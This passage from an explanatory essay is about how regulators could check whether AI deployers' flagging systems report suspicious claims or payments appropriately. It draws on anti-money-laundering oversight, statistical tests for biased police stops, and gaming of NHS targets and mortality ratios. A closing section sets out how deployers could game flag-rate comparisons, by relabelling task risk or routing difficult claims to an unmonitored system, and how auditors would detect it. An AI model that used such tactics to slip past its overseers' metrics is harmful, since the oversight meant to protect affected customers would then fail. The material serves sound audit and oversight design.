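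The UIF rates the risk of every report it receives from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgment. After an inspection, banks filed about 1.7 more high-risk reports (rated 3 or higher) a quarter and 1.6 more with lower ratings. About half of all reports were already high-risk, so that share hardly changed.

This is evidence against a pure crying-wolf effect. If banks had only lowered their threshold, the extra reports would have been weaker than the old ones and the share with high ratings would have fallen. That share rose by an estimated 3 percentage points, though judging by the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9. The banks probably also started looking harder for suspicious transactions. The later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi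 and colleagues, 2024), adds that the increase extended to reports that were useful to investigators, and finds some signs that banks became better at screening.

Italian banks also rate their own reports. They gave high ratings to about 65% of them, compared with the UIF's 50%. After an inspection, the share that banks rated highly rose by about 7 points, while the share that the UIF rated highly showed no clear change. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to give that impression. A regulator that lets AI deployers grade the seriousness of their own flags should expect the same uncertainty.

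The authorities did not choose banks at random, so some other difference between inspected and uninspected banks could explain part of the result. The finding is also compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure on a bank that isn't trying very hard produces more reports and better information, and does harm only when it becomes excessive. Italian banks in 2012 may not have reached that point.

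A few years earlier, Italian banks seemed more prone to filing needless reports. In 2009 Italy began to rely more on banks' own assessment of risk and less on fixed criteria. Reports then grew faster than banking activity, and in the first two years the UIF dismissed a larger share of those it analysed. Banks may have started to report on weaker evidence because the authorities punished them for missing laundering but not for filing needless reports. If so, they probably also missed less laundering, so the extra false alarms had some benefit.

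The evidence for a lower threshold is indirect. It is the ratio of reports to recorded crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking, which would also rise if banks were getting better at finding laundering. The later fall in dismissals is also hard to interpret, because the UIF introduced a new computer system at about the same time. Dismissals also don't directly measure the laundering that banks failed to report.

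How authorities enforce the rules may matter as much as the rules themselves. Gara and colleagues cite a comparison of the Netherlands and the United States, which had both moved from fixed criteria towards judgments of risk. Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks, and reports became more informative, while US supervisors relied on harsh sanctions, and banks simply filed more reports.

Italy's UIF received 162,059 reports in 2025, 11.5% more than in 2024, after two years of small declines, according to Silvestri in *The UIF Report 2025*. When presenting these figures, the UIF's director asked for quality rather than quantity. Nobody can say whether the increase is good news without knowing how many of the new reports were good.

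### What proves that a bank failed to report

Proof that a bank broke the law usually comes from particular transactions that it should have reported and did not.

In Italy, for example, inspectors who find a suspicious transaction that the bank never reported first ask the bank why. If its explanation is inadequate, they propose a penalty, and the finance ministry may make the final decision. Of the 325 inspections that Gara and colleagues studied, 77 led to some action because of shortcomings in reporting. Only 25 of the 325 focused mainly on reporting, so inspectors must have found many of these shortcomings during inspections with a different main focus.

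US authorities fined Riggs Bank $25 million, Arab Bank $24 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million in 2004 and 2005 for failing to file SARs. The formal complaint in American cases is usually that a bank lacked proper procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious activity. But Takáts points out that the practical test is whether the bank reported the transactions that later turned out to be suspicious.

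A weakness of this test is that a transaction that looks obviously criminal after a trial may have looked ordinary when the bank processed it, and nobody can fully reconstruct what the bank's staff knew at the time. Banks that fear being judged in hindsight have a reason to report everything. AmSouth also faced a criminal prosecution in Mississippi, which alarmed other banks because it suggested that too many authorities could punish them. The Justice Department later centralised decisions about such prosecutions, which Takáts took as a sign that the pressure on banks was easing.

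AI deployers could be easier to judge fairly than banks. If Alder's system processed a fraudulent claim without flagging it, the logs might contain the documents the system received, its instructions and its settings that day. The regulator could run the same claim through the same version of the system with normal settings. If the system flagged the claim, that would be much better evidence against Alder than a rate of 2 in 1,000.

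### Recent changes in the United States

US authorities are now trying to reduce unnecessary reports. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which they presented as a clarification of existing duties. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank doesn't have to file a SAR for a transaction close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports unless it has some reason to suspect a crime. For example, if a restaurant deposits $9,600 every Monday because that is what it takes in over a weekend, the bank shouldn't file a SAR each time.

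According to RegAlert's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the guidance also says banks don't have to separately review whether activity they have reported is continuing, or document decisions not to file. In FinCEN's announcement (2025), a Treasury official said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity" and direct resources towards the most serious threats.

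This is close to what Takáts recommended, although it works by narrowing what banks think they have to report, not by cutting fines or charging fees. It should make banks feel safer not filing, but it may also make low volumes harder to interpret. Examiners are still supposed to review individual filing decisions, and a bank that keeps no record of why it dismissed an alert gives them less to review. A regulator would have little reason to make the same concession to AI deployers, whose software can easily log such decisions.

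FinCEN has proposed a larger reform, a rule that would redefine what counts as an effective anti-laundering programme. *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (American Banker, 2026), a notice for a September web seminar, describes the proposal, which FinCEN had not yet finalised. In October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate about whether the overhaul would lead to smarter supervision or just weaker supervision.

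The number of SARs won't settle that debate. If a bank filed 1,200 SARs in 2025 and files 800 in 2026, it may have stopped reporting restaurants that deposit $9,600, or it may have cut the staff who read its alerts. Examiners must ask about the drop under their rule, but they will have to look at the transactions the bank no longer reports to learn which explanation is right.

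## Checking whether flags were justified, as studies of police stops do

For decades, researchers have tried to determine from police records whether officers had good grounds for stops and searches. Most of this work is about whether police act on weaker suspicion when the person is Black or Hispanic. Researchers can use the same methods to test whether one deployer's system raises flags on weaker or stronger suspicion than another's.

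### Who could have been stopped

An early analysis of traffic stops in Oakland, California, found that 56% of the drivers police stopped were Black, compared with 35% of the city's residents. *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops* (Grogger and Ridgeway, 2006) explains that this gap doesn't establish bias, because residents are the wrong comparison group. Some residents don't drive, and some drivers live elsewhere. Racial groups may also differ in how they drive and in how many patrols they pass. The right comparison is with everyone who committed a traffic offence in front of an officer. Nobody has a list of those people, a difficulty researchers call the benchmark problem.

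Each substitute for the missing list has faults. Licence records leave out visitors. Drivers hit in accidents that weren't their fault are a fair sample of who is on the road, but they don't show who was speeding. Roadside observers can count speeders, but one such survey would reportedly take 800 hours of work, and the racial mix of offenders depends on which offence is counted. On the New Jersey Turnpike, one survey found that nearly all drivers of every race exceeded the limit by at least 5 mph, while another found that Black drivers were more likely than others to exceed 80 mph. The fair benchmark therefore depends on how fast a driver must go before police will stop them.

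A bad benchmark can reverse a conclusion. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, discuss a study of fatal police shootings which found that most victims were white and concluded that police were not biased against minorities. That conclusion follows only if police encounter equal numbers of white and minority people. If 60% of victims were white but 80% of encounters were with white people, a minority person would be 2.7 times as likely as a white person to be shot in an encounter. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for using mobility data, which show where people go, to improve on counts of residents.

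An AI regulator has one advantage over researchers who study police stops, because an insurer's software can log every claim, including those it doesn't flag. But the log doesn't show which claims deserved a flag. Suppose two insurers each flag 100 of 20,000 claims for fraud, but one received 400 fraudulent claims and the other received 100. Their flag rates are equal, even though the first insurer missed at least 300 fraudulent claims.

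### Stops before and after dark

Grogger and Ridgeway found a way to test for bias without an outside benchmark. Officers can see a driver's race less easily after dark, so if race influences whom they stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight. The test compares the odds that a stopped driver is Black in daylight with the same odds after dark:

K = odds in daylight / odds after dark

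A K above 1 suggests bias against Black drivers.

Different people drive at noon and at midnight, which would distort a simple comparison of day and night. Grogger and Ridgeway therefore looked at stops between 5:19 and 9:06 in the evening, when it is dark in winter and light in summer. Someone who drives home from work at 6:30 probably does so all year.

| Oakland, June to December 2003 | Black share of stops in daylight | Black share of stops after dark |
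|---|---|---|
| All usable stops | 49% of 4,041 | 65% of 2,522 |
| Evening stops only | 52% of 392 | 57% of 738 |

For the evening stops, K is (0.52/0.48) / (0.57/0.43), or about 0.82. Adjusting for the exact time of day brings it to about 0.90, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.68 to 1.18. Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of racial profiling. With so few daylight stops, though, the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

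The test assumes that darkness makes race harder to see, that the mix of drivers at a given time of day does not depend on whether it is dark, and that officers report stops of Black and other drivers the same way in darkness as in daylight. The third assumption may not have held in Oakland, where an audit estimated that officers had failed to report as many as 70% of stops early in the study. If the officers who profiled drivers in daylight were also the ones who failed to report stops, the bias would be missing from the data.

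Street lighting weakens the first assumption. When *How Dark is Dark?* (Horrace and Rohlin, 2016) added streetlight locations to a version of the test in Syracuse, New York, the results moved towards finding profiling of Black drivers. Darkness hides race only partly, so K understates any bias. The test can therefore detect profiling but can't measure how much there is.

An AI regulator can make a similar comparison without relying on a natural change such as nightfall. It could run 10,000 of Alder's past claims through the same version of the model twice, once with Alder's standing instructions and once with neutral ones. If the system flags 20 claims the first time and 150 the second, the instructions almost certainly caused the difference, because the claims are identical. The regulator would still need to read the extra flags, since good instructions can also prevent pointless ones.

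### Comparing each officer with colleagues

*Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) looks for police officers who are behaving unusually by comparing each officer's stops with colleagues' stops at similar times and places and on similar assignments. Comparing an officer with the whole department is unfair if he patrols a mostly Black neighbourhood at night.

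The method weights colleagues' stops so that, as a group, they resemble the stops of the officer being assessed. If an officer makes most of his stops late at night in one precinct, colleagues' stops at that time and place count for more, and their daytime stops elsewhere count for less. A regression then adjusts for any differences that remain. Statisticians call this combination doubly robust because it gives the right answer if either the weights or the regression is correct. The method also controls the false discovery rate, which limits the share of flagged officers who are flagged by mistake when thousands are tested.

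Ridgeway and MacDonald applied the method to 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York in 2006. It flagged 15 of the nearly 3,000 officers who regularly made such stops. Black and Hispanic people made up a substantially larger share of these 15 officers' stops than their benchmarks predicted. Flagging every officer more than two standard deviations above their benchmark would have picked out nearly 70 by chance alone. A list of 15 is also short enough for a supervisor to examine each officer's work.

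The short list doesn't mean that the other officers were unbiased. Knox and colleagues calculated from two earlier studies of New York that police would not have made about a third of their stops of Black people if those people had been white. Both findings can be true, since a biased officer doesn't stand out among equally biased colleagues. Matching on place can also hide bias. If all officers search people on weaker suspicion in Black neighbourhoods, each will look normal for the neighbourhood.

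The method is easy to apply to AI deployers. In this invented example, 80% of Birch's claims involve commercial buildings, compared with only 20% of its peers' claims, and the rest involve phones.

| | Share of Birch's claims | Share of peers' claims | Weight on each peer claim | Peers' flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 80% | 20% | 4 | 2.2% |
| Phones | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.2% |

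The peers' flag rate is 0.6% without weights, which makes Birch's 2% look more than three times too high. Weighting raises the peers' rate to 1.8%, only slightly below Birch's. With two types of claim, weighting is equivalent to standardisation. Its advantage is that a regulator can match on many details at once, such as the amount claimed, the month and the model version, and can print the two sets of claims side by side to show Birch that the comparison is fair.

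Insurers don't handle the same claims, unlike officers who patrol the same street corner, so some of Birch's claims may have no good match at other insurers. A regulator may come closest to the New York study by comparing teams within a single large deployer that use the same system on the same kind of work.

### Comparing hit rates

The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at how decisions turn out instead of how often people make them. If police search Black drivers on weaker suspicion than white drivers, searches of Black drivers should find contraband less often. This outcome test needs no benchmark because the hit rate, the share of searches that find contraband, depends only on the people police searched.

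Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied this test to 1,582 searches in Maryland. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the difference in search rates was consistent with police trying to find drugs, without prejudice against Black drivers. Only 11% of the 97 searches of Hispanic drivers found drugs, which by the same logic suggests that police searched them on weaker suspicion.

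The result depends on what counts as a hit. In the version published in 2001, Knowles and colleagues add that if police care only about large drug finds, the same analysis would suggest bias against white drivers. A later paper by Dharmapala, also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, allowed for differences in the severity of offences and for the many offenders police never see. Depending on the assumptions, the Maryland data then fitted prejudice against Black men, the reverse, or no prejudice. An AI regulator would have to decide in advance whether a flag that uncovers a $40 invoice error counts as much as one that uncovers a staged fire.

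Hit rates also don't measure the burden on innocent people, as Grogger and Ridgeway point out. If police searched ten times as many drivers from one group as from another and found drugs in the same share of searches, the outcome test would show no bias, even though police had searched ten times as many innocent people from the first group. Similarly, an insurer with an average hit rate can still leave customers with valid claims waiting three weeks for a human to review them.

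### Why equal thresholds can give unequal hit rates

The outcome test has a more basic flaw. It is meant to reveal the threshold, the weakest suspicion on which an officer will search, but it relies on the hit rate, which is an average over all searches, including those where the officer was nearly certain. Two groups can face the same threshold and have different hit rates because one contains more obvious cases. Researchers call this infra-marginality.

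*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would indicate bias against Black drivers, even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

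The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose two banks, Cedar and Elm, use AI systems that escalate any payment with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Each system escalates 100 payments.

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline escalations | 50, each with a 12% chance of fraud | 50, each with a 12% chance of fraud |
| Fraud found among them | 6 | 6 |
| Clearer escalations | 50, each with a 60% chance of fraud | 50, each with a 20% chance of fraud |
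| Fraud found among them | 30 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 36% | 16% |

Elm's and Cedar's systems use the same threshold for escalating payments, but Cedar has a higher hit rate because more of its frauds are crude and easy to recognise. A regulator judging by hit rates would wrongly conclude that Elm's system escalates payments on much weaker suspicion.

Knowles and colleagues avoided this problem with a model in which drivers respond to the police. If police find drugs more often in one group, they search it more and its members carry drugs less, until searches are equally likely to find drugs in every group that police search. The average search is then as likely to find drugs as a borderline one. Critics object that this requires drivers to know exactly how likely police are to search them. The model is even less plausible for many AI flags. Fraudsters may learn what a system looks for, but flagging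 dark photographs doesn't make them brighter.

Some AI systems offer a more direct solution because they can log the estimated probability of fraud for every payment, a kind of record that police officers don't keep for the drivers they stop. The regulator could then compare only the borderline cases, where both banks have a hit rate of 12%. It would need more than 50 such cases from each bank, because chance alone could easily produce anything from 2 to 10 hits in 50. It would also have to check that the estimates are accurate, so that about 12% of payments with a score of 12% are fraudulent.

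### Estimating the threshold

When there are no scores, a regulator could try the threshold test that Simoiu and colleagues developed. It assumes that an officer judges the probability p that a driver has contraband, searches if p is at or above a threshold t, and then finds contraband with probability p. It also assumes that, among the drivers of one race whom a department stops, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve's mean is φ, and a second parameter, λ, determines how tightly the values cluster around the mean. The search rate is the share of the curve above t, and the hit rate is the average value of p above t.

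These two rates aren't enough to determine φ, λ and t. In one of Simoiu and colleagues' examples, police search 71% of red drivers with a 39% hit rate, and 64% of blue drivers with a 44% hit rate. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers would produce these figures, but so would 30% for red and 25% for blue if suspicion were distributed differently among blue drivers. The bias would be against red drivers in the first case and blue drivers in the second.

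The test gets around this by combining many departments. It assumes that φ and λ each depend on one effect for the driver's race and one for the department:

logit(φ) = race effect + department effect

log(λ) = race effect + department effect

The logit transformation keeps φ between 0 and 1. With four races and 100 departments, the data include 800 search and hit rates, while the model has 206 unknowns for the curves and 400 for the thresholds.

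Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are almost equal, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half as high. In Raleigh, the two tests give opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which suggests bias against white drivers, but the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%), which suggests bias against Black drivers. One plausible reason is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer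 seeing suspected contraband. Such searches usually succeed more often, which would raise the hit rate without a higher threshold.

The results held up in several checks, including one that found little difference between days of the week, as one would hope. However, the test assumes that any difference in thresholds within a department is due to race. The records don't show what an officer expected to find, so if officers search more readily for cocaine than for marijuana and suspect Black drivers of carrying cocaine more often, the test could wrongly indicate bias. Goel's later paper with Gaebler, *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (2025), acknowledges that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine them.

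For AI, deployers could replace races, and types of task could replace departments. The test would then assume that if a deployer's roof claims are unusually hard to judge, so are its claims of every other type. That may often be false, so if a deployer sets an explicit threshold, the regulator should ask for it. The test would be more useful for a language model that objects without a set threshold, since the regulator would have no number to look up.

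### Using both rates together

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test, which finds bias against a group only if police search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. They prove that when the two comparisons agree, the conclusion is correct under one main assumption, which is that one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk increases. This usually holds when officers find it about equally difficult to judge the risk of members of both groups. The assumption held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions.

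Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated bias against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against white people relative to Black people at about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research, but that doesn't independently prove that their own test is right.

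Cedar and Elm show the value and limits of this approach. If Cedar handled 5,000 payments and Elm 10,000, Cedar's system would escalate more often (2% against 1%) and be right more often. The combined test would be inconclusive, which is correct because the thresholds are the same. But if Cedar handled 10,000 payments and Elm 5,000, Elm's system would escalate more often and be right less often. The test would then wrongly indicate that Elm had the lower threshold, because fraud is much easier to recognise at Cedar, which violates the assumption.

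A regulator could still use the test to decide which deployers to question, since the test needs only two totals from each. But the regulator shouldn't treat an "inconclusive" result as clearing a deployer, because the test often misses moderate differences in thresholds when the groups' underlying risks are very different.

### What the records leave out

All the tests of searches start with people police had already stopped. Knox and colleagues argue that this can hide bias, because the decision to stop someone may itself be biased. Suppose police have 1,000 encounters with white people and 1,000 with minority people, and both groups behave the same way. Police stop anyone they suspect of a serious crime, but for minor matters they stop only minority people.

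| | White people | Minority people |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious crimes | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 20 | 20 |
| Stops for minor matters | 0 | 300 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 0 | 15 |
| Share of recorded stops with force | 20% | 9% |
| Share of all encounters with force | 2.0% | 3.5% |

Minority people are 75% more likely to experience force, but the records would make police seem more violent towards white people because the 900 white people whom police let pass are missing from them. Adding more details about each stop to the analysis wouldn't account for those 900 people.

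Knox and colleagues reanalysed about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. A conventional analysis implied that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people were discriminatory. After correcting for bias in the stops, they estimated 39%. The correction depends on the share of stops that police would not have made if the person had been white. That share can't be determined from the records, so they took it from the earlier studies. They also assumed that police never stop a white person they wouldn't have stopped if that person were Black or Hispanic. The 39% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that the conventional estimate was too low.

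Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, agreed that ignoring the missing encounters may severely understate the disparity in police violence, but disagreed about what to estimate. They found that an average effect of race among people already stopped is easy to misinterpret. They preferred to estimate the ratio of the risks that minority and white people face in any encounter, which also requires weaker assumptions.

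In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic about incomplete records. They consider prosecutors who decide whether to charge people after reading the police report. Even if the arrests were biased, a researcher can test whether prosecutors treat arrested people equally by comparing charging decisions in cases where the reports are alike except for race. This works if the researcher has all the relevant information the prosecutor had. It would fail if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that were missing from the researcher's files and more common in white people's cases. The method does not show whether police arrested the right people.

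The disagreement is partly about which decision to study. Knox and colleagues want to know the total effect of race on what happens when someone meets the police, so they need data on unrecorded encounters too. Gaebler and colleagues show that a later decision can be studied by itself. Researchers are still working out what else they can learn from incomplete records. With police violence as a hypothetical example, *Post-treatment problems* (2025) shows that recorded stops of white drivers can show how often police use violence against white drivers they would have stopped regardless of race.

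AI flags often involve two decisions as well. The system flags a claim, and then a person decides what to do about it. A regulator that has only the flagged claims can test whether Birch's staff dismiss flags too readily, provided it sees the information they had. But it can't learn whether the system flagged the right claims, because there is no record of whether a claim the system passed would have been a hit.

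### Reviewing cases that nobody flagged

Knox and colleagues suggest using traffic cameras to count everyone police could have stopped, or to take a representative sample of them and look for each person in the stop records. A regulator of AI deployers can do something similar by having reviewers read a random sample of unflagged tasks. Suppose the insurers Alder and Birch each process 100,000 claims, and reviewers check every flagged claim and 1,000 unflagged ones at each.

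| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 200 | 2,000 |
| Justified flags | 180 | 600 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 30% |
| Problems among 1,000 unflagged claims | 8 | 1 |
| Estimated problems among all unflagged claims | about 800 | about 100 |
| Share of all problems that the system flagged | 18% | 86% |

Alder's system misses more than four fifths of the problems, judging by the unflagged claims, but its hit rate is three times Birch's, so it would look better in a comparison of flagged claims alone. These estimates are rough because they rest on 8 problems at Alder and 1 at Birch. The number of missed problems could plausibly be from 350 to 1,570 at Alder and as high as 550 at Birch. Even within these ranges, Alder's system would catch at most about a third of its problems and Birch's at least half.

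The reviewers should not work for the insurer, which could improve or worsen its hit rate by changing which flags it calls justified. It would also help to mix flagged and unflagged claims and not tell reviewers which claims were flagged or which insurer they came from, so that reviewers don't look harder at claims they expect to be bad.

Finding rare problems takes larger samples. If reviewers found nothing wrong in 1,000 unflagged claims, there could still be about 300 bad ones among 100,000. A regulator can make better use of its reviewers by sampling more heavily where it expects problems. Suppose half of Alder's 800 missed problems are among 5,000 storm claims that it denied. A random sample of 500 of those would turn up about 40 problems, compared with about 4 in a random sample of 500 from all the unflagged claims. To estimate the company's total, the regulator would then have to give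 each sampled storm claim less weight, or it would greatly overestimate the number of problems Alder missed.

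## How deployers can manipulate their rates and how to detect it

A company that knows a regulator is comparing flag rates can change its rate without behaving any better. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary management in Britain. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people, because those who produce the figures change what they do. If honest insurers' AI systems have flagged about 10 claims in every 1,000 for years, that figure stops being a good benchmark once insurers learn that the regulator will inspect anyone far from it.

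### Targets in English health care

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines what happened when England pressed its health managers hard to meet numerical targets. From 2001 the government published star ratings of NHS organisations, based on about 50 targets, and managers with poor figures risked losing their jobs. Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody on England's waiting lists had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

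Some of the improvement was false. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to meet the limit. Some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were sure they could see them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

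Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the improvement was real. The studies they cite found gaming at between 7% and 33% of organisations, but nobody audited the figures systematically. Arguably, a government that wants good figures has little reason to look for false ones. An AI regulator that takes credit for improving flag rates would also be tempted not to check them.

### Changing the recorded difficulty of the work

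A hospital can lower its standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) by making its patients look more likely to die. The HSMR used to adjust for palliative care, since a hospital can't be expected to save patients who have come there to die. Recording a patient as palliative therefore lowered the hospital's ratio.

English hospitals used the palliative code for fewer than 400 deaths in April 2004 and more than 1,800 in June 2009, according to *Hospital standardised mortality ratios and their use as a measure of quality* (Robinson, 2010). By then, five hospitals were applying it to more than 30% of their deaths, while some never used it. Robinson worked for CHKS, a competitor of the company that published the HSMR, but he found the same problem in his own firm's ratio, which had fallen by about half in five years although the number of hospital deaths had barely changed (225,439 in 2004–05 and 222,738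 in 2008–09).

The palliative code caused only part of that fall. Hospitals had also started to record more illnesses per patient, perhaps because their payments had begun to depend on those records. The average predicted risk of death rose by a third, which by itself would lower the ratio by a quarter.

Mid Staffordshire, the trust where investigators found severe failings in emergency care, benefited from such differences in coding. Hawkes (2010), in *Patient coding and the ratings game*, reports that a 2009 guide based on death rates ranked it the ninth safest in England. Its ratio for patients with broken hips was under 20, against a national average of 100.

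Brian Jarman, who helped develop the ratio that Telstra Health UK now publishes, told the public inquiry in 2011 that the coding was deliberate. During 2008, the share of patients recorded as palliative had risen to about 30% at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at the George Eliot trust and 78% at Walsall. Jarman said that for these figures to be right, all three would have had to turn into hospitals for the dying overnight. New rules had allowed wider use of the code a year earlier, but these trusts changed their coding only when regulators began to investigate Mid Staffordshire. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone planned the change.

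A high palliative rate can also have an innocent explanation. At the East and North Hertfordshire trust, the share of deaths coded as palliative rose from 9.92% in 2008 to 43.5% in 2012–13, the highest in the country. In The Comet's *Lister Hospital Trust refutes claims of trying to ‘hide poor care’*, the trust says that it runs a hospice, had expanded it, and had previously coded these patients inaccurately. Running the hospice can't explain the increase, because the trust had done so since 2006, but the expansion and the earlier inaccurate coding could.

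The code also didn't distinguish patients who came to hospital for palliative care from those who came for treatment and deteriorated. If a surgeon's mistake left a patient dying, the hospital could record the patient as palliative and so partly excuse the death. The SHMI avoids this problem by not adjusting for palliative care. According to NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026), trusts vary too much in how they record palliative care, so readers get each trust's coding rate separately.

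An AI deployer could do the same by relabelling its tasks. Deployer A, the invented company with 90,000 routine and 10,000 high-risk tasks, recorded 870 flags against an expected 580, a ratio of 1.5. Peers' systems flag 0.2% of routine tasks and 4% of high-risk ones, so each routine task that A relabels as high-risk adds 0.038 expected flags. Relabelling 7,632 tasks, or 8.5% of its routine ones, would bring A's ratio down to 1.

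Hiding a low ratio this way is harder. If A had suppressed most of its flags and recorded only 290, it would have to relabel 7,632 of its 10,000 high-risk tasks as routine to reach a ratio of 1. An auditor would be much more likely to notice mislabelling on that scale.

### Choosing easier cases

Surgeons can improve their results by turning away the patients most likely to die. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Early studies of New York found that these report cards had dramatically improved care.

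Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, objected that those studies looked only at patients who had the operation. If surgeons refuse the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on will fall even if more people die overall. The researchers therefore also followed elderly heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Almost everyone who survives the first moments of a heart attack goes to hospital, so surgeons can't affect who is in this group. The researchers compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere in the country.

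They measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to patients in other states, while heart attack patients did not. Operations on heart attack patients increased, but only among the healthier ones.

| Heart attack patients with a hospital stay in the previous year | Usual rate | Estimated effect of report cards |
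|---|---|---|
| Back in hospital with heart failure within a year | 9.4% | +2.3 percentage points |
| Back in hospital with another heart attack within a year | 5.5% | +0.5 percentage points |

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Mortality among these sicker patients rose by 0.82 percentage points in one version of the analysis and did not clearly change in the other. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

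Their conclusion depends on nothing else having changed in New York and Pennsylvania at the same time. The researchers still found harm to sicker patients when they compared the two states with only three nearby ones, which makes a coincidence less likely. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, but other surveys of surgeons found little effect.

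Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) describes later research by Chen and Meinecke, which found that surgeons both selected patients and gave better care when report cards were public. Keeping the results private gives surgeons less reason to select patients, but also less reason to improve.

An insurer could leave its AI with easier claims by moving difficult ones to a system the regulator doesn't monitor. Suppose Birch's AI handles 1,000 claims, of which 100 are disputes over old roofs that produce 15 of its 20 flags. If Birch sends those disputes to an older program that keeps no record of flags, the AI's rate drops from 20 flags per 1,000 claims to 5 per 900, or about 5.6 per 1,000. The customers with old roofs lose whatever protection the flags gave them. A regulator can apply Dranove and colleagues' solution by asking for the outcomes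 of all of Birch's claims, including those that never reached the AI.

### Records that don't match

Connecticut requires police to record the race of drivers they stop. In 2018 investigators found that four state troopers had invented tickets to look more productive. In June 2023 university analysts published an audit of the whole force.

Auditors compared Connecticut troopers' records with the tickets that had reached the courts. They had "a high level of confidence" that troopers had falsified at least 25,966 records (Connecticut Public, 2023). According to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023), troopers had also left at least 16,000 tickets out of the racial data, and the errors had declined every year.

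False records of this kind can hide bias. If an officer tickets 100 drivers, 40 of them Black, and then invents 25 tickets for white drivers, the recorded share of Black drivers falls from 40% to 32%. The ACLU of Connecticut's *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024) accuses the police of reporting too many stops of white drivers and too few of others.

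A second inquiry found much less deliberate falsification. Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, interviewed officers and read their emails. CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024) quotes her finding that 74 of the 81 serving officers identified in the audit were unlikely to have committed intentional misconduct. Some of the missing tickets were for parking and similar offences, or were town tickets, which never appear in the court database. One trooper may have entered verbal warnings as tickets to impress his supervisors, according to News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*.

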